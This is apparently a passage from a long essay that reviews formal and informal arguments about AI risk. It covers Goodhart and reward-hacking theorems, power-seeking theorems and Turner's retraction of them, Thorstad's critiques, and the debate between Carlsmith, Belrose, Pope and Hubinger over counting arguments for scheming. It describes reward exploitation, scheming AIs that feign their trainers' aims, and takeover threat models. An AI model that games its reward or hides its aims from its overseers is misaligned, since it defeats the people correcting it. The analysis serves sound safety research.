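Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concluded that people should not optimize a flawed measurement too hard if its error is heavy-tailed, but can optimize it as hard as they like if the error is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both cases for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value, raising the required score eventually returns the expected true value to its level without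 selection. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a bell curve, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises.

"Catastrophic" here means only that optimizing the proxy ends up no better than not optimizing at all. With independent errors, the result cannot be worse than that. A higher true value always makes it easier to reach the required score, so selection never lowers the average true value. The model therefore cannot represent the outcome in which the robot destroys what its proxy leaves out.

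El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

### Staying close to the base model

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually penalize it for moving away from the base model they started with. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

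KL(P, Q) = sum over outputs x of P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the new model produces x, and Q(x) is the probability that the base model does. Training aims to maximize the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence. The hope is that the learned reward is accurate enough for outputs similar to those of the base model.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. In that case, for any average reward, however high, and any positive divergence, however small, some policy achieves that reward within that divergence.

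Suppose that the base model makes an error of at least 1,000 in the reward once in a billion outputs. A new policy that makes such errors once in a hundred outputs gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Suppose also that errors of at least a million occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A policy that makes them once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. Using even larger and rarer errors brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the error followed a standard bell curve, a policy would need a divergence of at least 50 to gain 10. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the new policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so its true value barely changes, however high its reward.

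Unlike this half of the result, the reassuring half requires error and true value to be independent. If they are also light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit.

The negative result only proves that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that reward and divergence will more likely grow together, which could let true value grow too. They consider failure more likely when developers hold divergence fixed. Their informal argument concerns a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe those exploits are. To gain reward without increasing divergence, it can make its exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by either exploiting less often or giving worse answers. Once the reward is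 very large, giving worse answers reduces its reward much less than exploiting less often does.

Developers can avoid the heavy-tailed case by using a bounded reward. Reinforcement learning researchers did this with Atari games by limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a bound can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. With a bounded reward, it would have no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

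### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the heavy-tailed assumption holds for real reward models. They used two open models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the written texts looked roughly like a bell curve. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

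Random sampling seldom reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring string scored only slightly above normal text and was extremely improbable. A policy that used it in 1 per cent of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed example above, a divergence of 0.15 was enough to gain 10.

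The assumption behind the alarming theorem appears to fail for these two models, but Kwa and colleagues do not conclude that the problem is solved. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Heavy tails are common in other fields, so future sources of reward may have them. Two fairly small models are also weak evidence about larger ones.

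A stricter critic could reject the heavy-tail assumption without any measurements. A language model's input length is limited, so it accepts only finitely many inputs, and a reward defined on a finite set cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues mention this in a footnote and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well and it reaches large enough values. This is reasonable because the assumption, though strictly false for every such model, only needs to be close enough to the truth over the range that training can reach.

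### When error and value are not independent

The assumption of independence looks weaker still, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it "seems to be violated in practice". Readers of the earlier online version had objected that the usual fear concerns proxies that work in ordinary conditions and fail in others, not proxies with independent noise. A smiling face normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. A good judge can normally tell whether a research proposal is sound, but not if the proposal contains expert psychological manipulation.

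One defence of independence is that the features that make a proposal better may be roughly unrelated to those, such as an optimistic tone, that raise its rating for no good reason. Thomas called independence a strong assumption but expected similar results under much weaker ones. For instance, he would not have been surprised by a proof that optimization is safe if the error is light-tailed at every level of true value and true value is not too badly behaved.

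Kwa and colleagues found a counterexample to a natural version of this. True value follows a standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A score of 10 then requires either a true value of 10 or an ordinary true value with an error of at least 9. Both are rare, but the second is vastly more likely, so high scores come almost entirely from ordinary outputs. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value approaches 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because outputs with a true value near 1 need slightly less error to reach a high score, but either way the gain stops. If the standard deviation had been 2 everywhere, the expected true value would have grown without limit, so in this case making the measure perfectly accurate for the best outputs removes the benefit of optimizing it further.

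The reassuring theorem assumes that error and value are independent. When that assumption fails, the outlook is worse, because developers lose the guarantee that light tails are enough. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and value probably also explains why another team measured over-optimization, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

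### Guarantees and warnings from geometry

Other theorems do not treat the error as random. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy's expected total while lowering that of the true reward. The paper proves that unhackability is almost impossible when the agent can choose any policy, including randomized ones. An unhackable proxy must then rank all policies the same way as the true reward, unless one of the two gives every policy the same expected total.

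A policy's value is computed from how often it visits each state, so changing those visits can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each visit to A or B, and the proxy counts only visits to A. A policy that makes one more visit to A, two fewer to B and one more to some worthless state raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. Some change of this kind exists whenever two reward functions differ in more than scale or a constant. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, the list may not allow such a change. Skalse and colleagues show that there are then useful unhackable pairs, in which raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

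This result is a very general warning, but it doesn't predict much. It establishes that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that optimizing the proxy does harm overall. For example, if the proxy has independent, normally distributed errors, some high-scoring outputs are worse than some low-scoring ones, but selecting for high scores still picks better outputs on average.

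Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same geometry to work out when to stop training. Each reward function points in a direction in the space of visit counts, and a small angle between two of them means that they mostly agree. If the true reward lies within 40 degrees of the proxy, any step within 50 degrees of the proxy's direction cannot lower the true reward. Training may begin with such steps, but it later has to turn because only some visit counts are possible. They propose stopping before the turn becomes too sharp, and prove that this avoids the fall in true reward. Their method requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so developers must know something about how wrong the proxy is.

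Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a positive bound that requires only a correlation between proxy and true reward instead of independence. Scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation, assumed to be positive. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A new policy can exploit this remainder only as far as it departs from the base policy, and a measure called chi-squared divergence, written χ², limits how far that is. The result is:

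average true reward ≥ [average proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the new policy raises the proxy by 1, true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

Chi-squared divergence works where KL divergence fails because it depends on the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The two policies in the heavy-tailed example have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule them out. It would also rule out good policies that often do things the base policy almost never does, so the guarantee is most useful when the base policy is already competent.

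### What opposite verdicts do to the law

These theorems refute one form of Goodhart's law, the claim that optimizing any imperfect proxy hard enough always stops helping. The case of two independent bell curves is a counterexample, which is enough to refute a universal claim. A critic who makes this point does not rely on the disputed inference, because they are refuting the claim itself rather than pointing to a failed assumption in a theorem.

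Few people who worry about AI need Goodhart's law to hold in every case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the law as covering cases where further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", which leaves room for cases where it is neither. The theorems sort some of these cases by the conditions that produce them, with the error models dealing with luck and the omitted-attribute models with trade-offs. If Kwa and colleagues are right that the reward models they tested have light tails, this weakens the worry that training will select for lucky error, but it does not show whether the designers left something important out of the proxy.

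Rejecting a theorem's conclusion because its assumptions fail is harder to defend when two theorems reach opposite conclusions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that a system can vary attributes freely. Someone might argue that trained systems cannot do this, so proxies are safe. The same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that proxies are dangerous, because the reassuring theorem of Kwa and colleagues assumes that error and value are independent, and they are not. Both arguments treat a sufficient condition as a necessary one, and their conclusions about the same system contradict each other.

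Some who expect harm reply that the favourable conditions are narrow, so we should expect the unfavourable outcome by default. One commenter on the race between capability and value learning argues that it goes well in fewer possible worlds, and that those who expect it to go well bear the burden of proof. But counting possible worlds doesn't show how probable they are, which was also the problem with counting reward functions. Developers also try to make the good cases more likely by choosing proxies, replacing them and stopping training early.

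Anyone who uses Goodhart's law as a premise in an argument about AI has to say which mechanism they mean and why a given system meets its conditions. Some conditions can be at least partly measured, such as the tail of a reward model's scores or how well those scores correlate with careful human judgement under the base policy. Others, such as whether the proxy omits something people would hate to lose, depend on value judgements that can't be made by measuring the proxy.

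## The view that a failed proof should lower concern

Suppose someone became more worried about AI after reading a power-seeking theorem, and later learned that its assumptions fail for trained systems. On one view, this person should now worry less, because they should give up whatever confidence they drew from the proof. They should also check which of their other beliefs depended on it. This view can be correct even if AI is dangerous.

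The history of the theorems supports the view that a failed proof should lower concern. By Thorstad's account, theorists turned to proofs because prose had persuaded too few people. Readers who already found the prose convincing can give up a theorem with little effect on their concern, but the theorem's defenders can't expect the readers it persuaded to stay convinced without it.

### Turner's change of mind

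Turner at first defended the study of optimal policies when another researcher told him, in an online discussion, that thinking about them at all was misguided. The critic said that the best possible arrangement of neurons for human reproductive success would probably have people born knowing enormous amounts, which does not help anyone predict what people do. Turner compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that one then adjusts for the real-world differences that matter. He also argued that if avoiding shutdown serves most goals better, and people can see that it does, then a superintelligent system can see it too, even if its policy is not optimal. The critic answered that some simplifications make people understand a subject less well, and that the goals an agent might learn are very different from the reward functions someone might write down.

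Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been right, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning, but not for policies that are optimal under a reward function.

In 2024 Turner was harsher. He joked that publishing the 2021 paper and its sequel had made him something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He said he had misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. He found the same idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom called reinforcement learning unpromising because a sufficiently intelligent system would tend to take over its own reward signal. Turner replied that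 reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the system during training, and that reinforcement learning had since given developers their best tools for making models behave as intended.

Turner argued for lowering concern because people had based research and policy requests on such arguments. An early mistake can influence which problems researchers work on, which safety techniques they consider necessary and which laws activists request. When he wrote, lobbyists and researchers were making policy requests in Washington, and he thought some of these requests rested on unsound arguments. He therefore urged readers to reverse the changes in belief that the bad arguments had caused.

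He mainly criticized a counting argument for expecting scheming, where an AI pretends to share its trainers' aims so it can pursue others later. Without that argument, he said, the probability of scheming falls sharply. Researchers could then rely more on experiments with future systems, because they would have less reason to fear that a system was hiding its aims during the test.

Turner said he was not making a positive case that alignment is easy, and his argument did not cover training that deliberately makes a system autonomous. When a reader described training a system on rewards for outcomes for a very long time, until it learns to pursue specific outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. He was worried about people giving AI agents large-scale projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and power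 becoming concentrated in opaque systems and their owners. He still wanted developers to test for scheming, and he thought rules requiring countermeasures if anyone observes autonomous power-seeking were reasonable.

Turner does go beyond withdrawing support when he concludes that scheming is improbable. A reader who drops a worthless argument returns to the probability they would have given without it, so scheming becomes improbable only if that probability was low. One reader asked Turner why his was so low. Another agreed that scaling up models and lightly training them on human feedback would probably not produce a schemer, but put the chance nearer to 5 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. Turner had warned that a failed argument need not have a sound replacement, since intuitions are sometimes wrong. That is true, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely scheming is.

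### Thorstad's attack on the prose

In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad criticized only the theorems. He concluded that the argument from power-seeking would need "alternative support", which might come from theorems that avoid his objections or from less formal arguments. In the 2026 paper, he also examined a less formal argument. He needed to do this because his objections to the theorems could not refute an argument that does not use them.

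The argument Thorstad examines has two premises. The first is that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people would find undesirable. The second is that such agents would probably pursue some ends so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that this definition of "misaligned" is too broad. It includes a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which isn't a threat. To be dangerous, he argues, a system must either give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that harm.

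Those who expect misalignment cite cases in which training went wrong. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will occur and that some will go undetected. But he denies that any known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree of error the argument needs, and he notes that many involve very simple systems. He expects these errors to become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

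He also questions whether advanced systems would take instructions as literally as the examples suggest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he suggested giving people tumours, it refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

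This exchange shows that a language model can supply a moral constraint that the instruction left out. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal over a long period with real resources. Thorstad's own working paper distinguishes understanding that an act is wrong from being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad allows that someone could argue that superintelligent agents would have the understanding without the motivation, but says that this "must be argued for, not assumed". Anyone who infers that a model has good motives because it gives good answers must also argue for that inference.

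Thorstad concludes that these leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree. He thinks the two arguments he chose are representative of many, though perhaps not all, arguments for that claim. He does not conclude that the claim is false.

Thorstad then compares the strength of the arguments with the attention the risk receives. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on existential risks from AI, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill aimed largely at those risks. Thorstad regards power-seeking as one of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI. The other, which he has challenged separately, is the singularity hypothesis, roughly that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. He doesn't tell governments to drop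 the subject, but he concludes that it has become more urgent to find arguments strong enough to match the policy interest. He adds that doubts about speculative future threats may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

### How far the critics go

Other critics examine the thesis of instrumental convergence itself rather than a particular theorem. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test whether the thesis is true of an agent whose desires are chosen at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only that such an agent will tend to preserve its options, keep its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Showing that it will seek power in a dangerous way requires further assumptions about what it wants and how it came to want it.

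Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, builds his own formal account and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He thinks the claim may have little predictive use, because without substantive information about an agent's goals one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. But he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are also the agents that worry people most.

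*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) examines the prose argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. One gap Grace finds concerns an assumption that the argument may share with the formal models, that an AI system always maximizes some utility function. Such a system would have a reason to control anything that affects the result, which would make many goals dangerous. But no physical system can always maximize a utility function, because the computation is intractable. Grace calls systems that push towards goals without maximizing anything "pseudo-agents", and counts people among them. She imagines a house-tidying machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to do so or trying to make itself more consistent. She does not think this settles the matter,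 because humans may not be very close to maximizers either, yet they seem close enough to be alarming.

The table sets out what each of these critics argues, concludes and leaves open.

| Critic | What the critic argues | What the critic concludes | What the critic leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2023–24 | Reward need not become a system's goal, and counting possible systems does not predict what training produces | His published theorem is practically irrelevant to alignment, and scheming is improbable unless people train for autonomy | Whether alignment is easy; the danger from misuse and from deliberately built agents |
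| Thorstad, 2024 | Leading theorems do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They give the argument from power-seeking no strong direct support | Better theorems or informal arguments |
| Thorstad, 2026 | A leading informal argument does not establish it either | The present level of policy concern needs a stronger argument | Whether the claim is true; arguments he did not examine |
| Gallow | Random desires yield only a few shared tendencies | Dangerous power-seeking does not follow without further assumptions | Whether real systems will satisfy such assumptions |
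| Tarsney | Options cannot always be ranked by power when goals are unknown | The thesis is partly true but may predict little | Agents that could gain near-absolute power |
| Grace | The prose argument has many gaps | The risk is a reasonable concern, but she sees no case for calling it overwhelmingly likely | Whether the gaps can be filled |

None of these five authors argues that the worry is answered because a theorem's assumptions fail for trained systems, and neither do the critics of the Goodhart theorems. Neth repairs the theorem he attacks, the online critic of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leaves the outcome open, and Kwa and colleagues find light tails in two reward models but don't claim the problem is solved. These eight critics are a small group of careful writers, and people may well make the disputed inference more freely in conversation. Turner comes closest to it when he infers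 a low probability of scheming from the failure of the counting argument, but he limits this conclusion to one kind of training and relies on a low starting estimate.

Most of these critics claim only that an argument, formal or informal, gives less support than its defenders thought. If they are right, people who relied on the argument should be less concerned, though how much less depends on their other beliefs.

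### An example with invented odds

Suppose, for example, that before hearing any argument, someone puts the odds of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent. They find the informal argument fairly good and triple the odds. They then read a theorem that seems to support it and double the new odds. Multiplying the odds like this follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence. Each multiplier is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

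| What the person accepts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The informal argument | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The informal argument and the theorem | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The informal argument, after the theorem fails | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Neither, after a premise that both need fails | 1 to 9 | 10% |

If a critic shows only that the theorem requires optimal policies and that trained systems do not follow them, the person should go back from 40 per cent to 25. If the critic shows that trained systems do not pursue goals in any sense that matters, both arguments lose a premise, and the person should go back to the starting estimate of 10 per cent, not to zero. Grace's point about pseudo-agents could have this larger effect if real systems are far enough from maximizers.

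A failed proof can leave concern slightly lower than it was before the search for a proof began. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious search for a sound theorem would succeed 40 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, which is why finding one doubles the odds. The search would then fail 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent of the time if it were not, so a failure should multiply the odds by three quarters. The person who was at 25 per cent before the search should end at 20. Anyone who would have counted success as evidence of danger has to count failure as some evidence against it. However, refuting one theorem does not complete the search, and the effect is small if sound theorems are hard to find whether or not the danger is real.

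The example also counts against people who defend the worry. Suppose someone at 40 per cent accepts that the theorem does not apply to trained systems, and stays at 40 per cent. Unless they learned something else at the same time, the theorem was never part of their reason for concern. They can say so, but then they should not have presented it to others as support.

A theorem that served a different purpose is a partial exception. For instance, the power-seeking theorem's answer to the charge of anthropomorphism still holds when the optimality assumption fails. Someone who doubled the odds partly because of that answer should reverse only the part of the increase that depended on the failed assumption.

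### Who has to prove what

The main reply is that low confidence in an argument for danger is not the same as high confidence in safety. In the example, withdrawing both arguments returns the person to 10 per cent. Lowering that to 1 per cent would take evidence eleven times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, and pointing out a false assumption in a theorem does not provide it.

In her own critique, Grace writes that a gap in an argument is "not necessarily unfillable", and that someone may already have filled it in work she has not read. One gap she identifies is whether many goals give an agent a reason to take over the universe. She wants romance, for example, and controlling the universe would help a little, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that it isn't worth considering. Taking over might be easier for an AI system, but she says the argument doesn't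 establish how much easier, or whether that would be enough to make it the best plan. Such questions could turn out either way, and her overall guess is that enough of them might turn out badly for the risk to be a reasonable concern.

Critics and defenders also disagree about the starting probability. In the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objects when people answer criticism of a strong claim about the long-term future by giving it a modest probability, say 1 per cent, without new evidence, and then point out that the stakes are enormous. He argues that anyone can invent rival claims with equally high stakes. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most of the countless possible claims of this sort exclude one another, so most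 must be very improbable. He concludes that, without a good argument, the default probability for such a claim is trivial.

Thorstad's opponent in that dispute, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, had written that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In a reply to Thorstad's post, Yetter-Chappell says his figures were illustrations for readers with similar starting estimates. He objected that Thorstad had called the case for a claim "inconclusive" as if that were enough to rule it out. He also denies that the carols scenario is remotely as credible as the claim they were discussing, that existential risk is high now but will later fall sharply and stay low.

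That dispute is more about the value of the far future than about AI, but it shows why two people can agree that a theorem has failed and still disagree about what to do. Someone who starts at one in a million and accepts both arguments in the invented example ends at about six in a million. When both arguments fail, this person returns to one in a million and the other to 10 per cent, although they have responded to the evidence in the same way. Yetter-Chappell is right that an inconclusive argument does not rule out a risk, and Thorstad is right that high stakes are not by themselves evidence of how probable it is.

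Some who expect harm would put the burden of proof on the other side. In an online debate about the classic arguments, one participant compared AI goals to the surface of a distant Earth-sized planet. Nobody has seen the surface, but one can be very confident that it doesn't match a particular map, because that map is a tiny part of what is possible. He argued that goals that would turn out well are likewise a small part of the possible goals, so those who say AI will be fine by default have to prove it. The other participant called this circular because it assumes that goals are normally unbounded and concerned only with consequences, and then concludes that other kinds of goals would be hard to get.

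The power-seeking theorem could have helped break this circle if counting reward functions were a good guide to the goals training produces. Without that link, the person making the planet comparison still needs an independent reason to think training rarely produces safe goals.

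## The view that the refuted version was never the argument

Someone defending an AI risk argument can accept that a refutation is correct but deny that it matters, because it refutes something they never argued. This reply is hard to make about the power-seeking theorems, because researchers who held the worry wrote the theorems and published the assumptions. It is easier to make when the argument existed only in prose and a critic supplied the precise version. This happened in 2024, in a dispute over the argument that training will produce scheming AIs because so many different goals could lead an AI to scheme.

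### The informal steps

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what goal a model is likely to have if it pursues goals, understands that it is in training and scores well there. Suppose training rewards it for gold coins collected during an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to score well. The model might value exactly those coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. Each of these is a fairly specific goal. But it might instead want to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. If scoring well now is a good way to gain power later, any of these long-term goals gives the model a reason to collect coins in training, which makes it a schemer. So there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, and, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

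Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not give it the most weight. It works only if training is about equally likely to select each individual model, and he sees no clear reason to assume that. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat it. Counting also leaves out how strongly training selects among models. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and he understands that a large training run may take more than a million steps.

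Carlsmith is moved instead by what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select one. The number of goals still matters in this version. A model could also behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility much weight, because only one odd goal would produce it. He describes the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal. Taking everything together, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level, on long and varied real-world tasks.

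### The same steps applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the form of the strict argument to overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples without learning the pattern behind them.

| Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|
| A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well | A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function |
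| A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal | A network that overfits can give almost any answer to problems it has not seen |
| So more schemers than non-schemers score well | So more networks overfit than generalize |
| Other things equal, expect training to select a schemer | Other things equal, expect training to select a network that overfits |

They use an experiment on addition to show how false the conclusion on the right is. The task was to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function here assigns one of those sums to each pair, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions, a number about 430 million digits long. The training set had 992 problems. Requiring the right answer to all of them shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. A function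 picked at random from those that remain would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, or about 5,000 correct answers in nearly 100 million. Actual networks trained on the 992 problems solve new ones.

Counting functions also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions that fail on unseen data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse. Networks can represent the bad functions, however. Another team trained networks to do badly on unseen data and got models that fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance elsewhere. These models were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

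Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's implications depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If one counts a die's possible orientations in space instead of its six faces, the rule implies that dice will often land balanced on a corner. Some philosophers would save the rule by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. A defender could then say that an AI's goal explains its behaviour, so one may count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that a trained network probably has no separate slot that holds its goal. They think it has many habits triggered by particular situations, and that people use the word "goal" to summarize the resulting behaviour.

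They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The overfitting parallel cannot support a number that low, because it only removes a reason to expect scheming. They also offer some positive evidence against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it could now escape. But the essay's most striking claim depends on this evidence, which is its least developed part. They give it "very briefly" and leave the details to a later post.

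### Three replies

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, a leading defender of the view that scheming is likely, answered in the online discussion that the critics had counted the wrong things. He agreed that nobody can validly count functions, but wrote that the arguments he likes "are and always have been about parameterizations rather than functions". A parameterization is one setting of all the numbers that training adjusts inside a network, and many settings can compute the same function. He also used programs to illustrate the point, noting that a programmer can write the same rule in many ways, or write it once and pad it with comments that do nothing.

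An example with invented numbers shows why this changes the result. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A program that states the rule for addition needs 20 bits for the rule, and the other 80 can be anything, so there are 2⁸⁰ such programs. A program that stores the training answers in a table needs 50 bits for the table, and the other 50 allow at most 2⁵⁰ such programs. The programs with tables can compute far more different functions, but the programs with the rule outnumber them by about a billion to one. If we count programs this way, we should expect networks to generalize. Hubinger therefore held that his kind of counting argument is consistent with, and even predicts, what people observe about neural networks. He accepted that some people make the simpler argument Belrose and Pope refuted, but said it was not his.

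Another commenter called the comparison with overfitting a strawman. They pointed out that Carlsmith had set out the strict argument without endorsing it, and doubted that anyone serious had assumed all goals were equally likely, since nearly all the earlier arguments are in terms of "complexity" and "bits". They were more sympathetic to the essay's doubts about whether networks have goals in the required sense.

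Carlsmith welcomed the critique and said he would significantly change his overall estimate of the danger if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus. The essay claims to survey the main arguments, but he denied that it does. His report also discusses two that depend on the path training takes. In one, the model picks up a long-term goal because that goal happens to produce good behaviour early on, and starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, training turns a model into a schemer because that is the shortest route to a higher score. He agreed that the variety of scheming goals plays some part in both, but did not agree that they merely restate the counting argument.

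Carlsmith also defended the hazy argument. Belrose and Pope had parodied it too, with the argument that there seem to be lots of ways to overfit, so overfitting deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith thought that would have been a reasonable opinion before anyone had evidence about whether networks overfit. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian, and we learn that Bob played golf last week even though the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith would still think there was a good chance that Bob ate Chinese food on Saturday. He would change his mind about schemers if some feature of training explained why networks don't overfit and also counted against schemers. The usual candidate is a preference for simplicity, but some people argue that schemers are simpler.

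The restaurant case supports only a modest starting weight. Someone who has seen the numbers mislead once about Bob has some reason to trust them less next time, even without knowing what he likes. Carlsmith himself said that counting is for people with no better evidence, and that he would give it much less weight if good evidence emerged about what training favors.

### What the critics answered

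Belrose and Pope disputed that they had attacked a weak version. One of them wrote that counting functions was the most natural reading of the argument and its strongest form, because it is at least clear why there would be "more" schemers among functions. The claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than produce honest models is a factual one that could easily be false. They also saw little difference between the strict and hazy arguments, since both spread probability roughly evenly over outcomes of a process nobody understands well.

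In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner argued that a sound version would have to estimate what share of all parameter settings leads to scheming. That is much harder than counting functions, because one must ask both what a network does and in how many ways its architecture could do it. Hubinger had agreed that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to make such arguments effectively, so Turner did not see how the real argument could have been about parameters all along. Turner's call to undo the changes in belief caused by bad arguments came out of the same dispute, and his warning that a failed argument may have no sound replacement applies here too.

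Another complaint is that nobody can test an argument that has no fixed statement. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) direct this complaint at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they regard as the nearest thing to a standard case for catastrophe. Barnett and his co-authors have an interest in the outcome, because they founded a company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. They complain that the book relies on parables and analogies without setting out its premises. They also write that when new evidence seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares, the reply is always that the theory had allowed for it.

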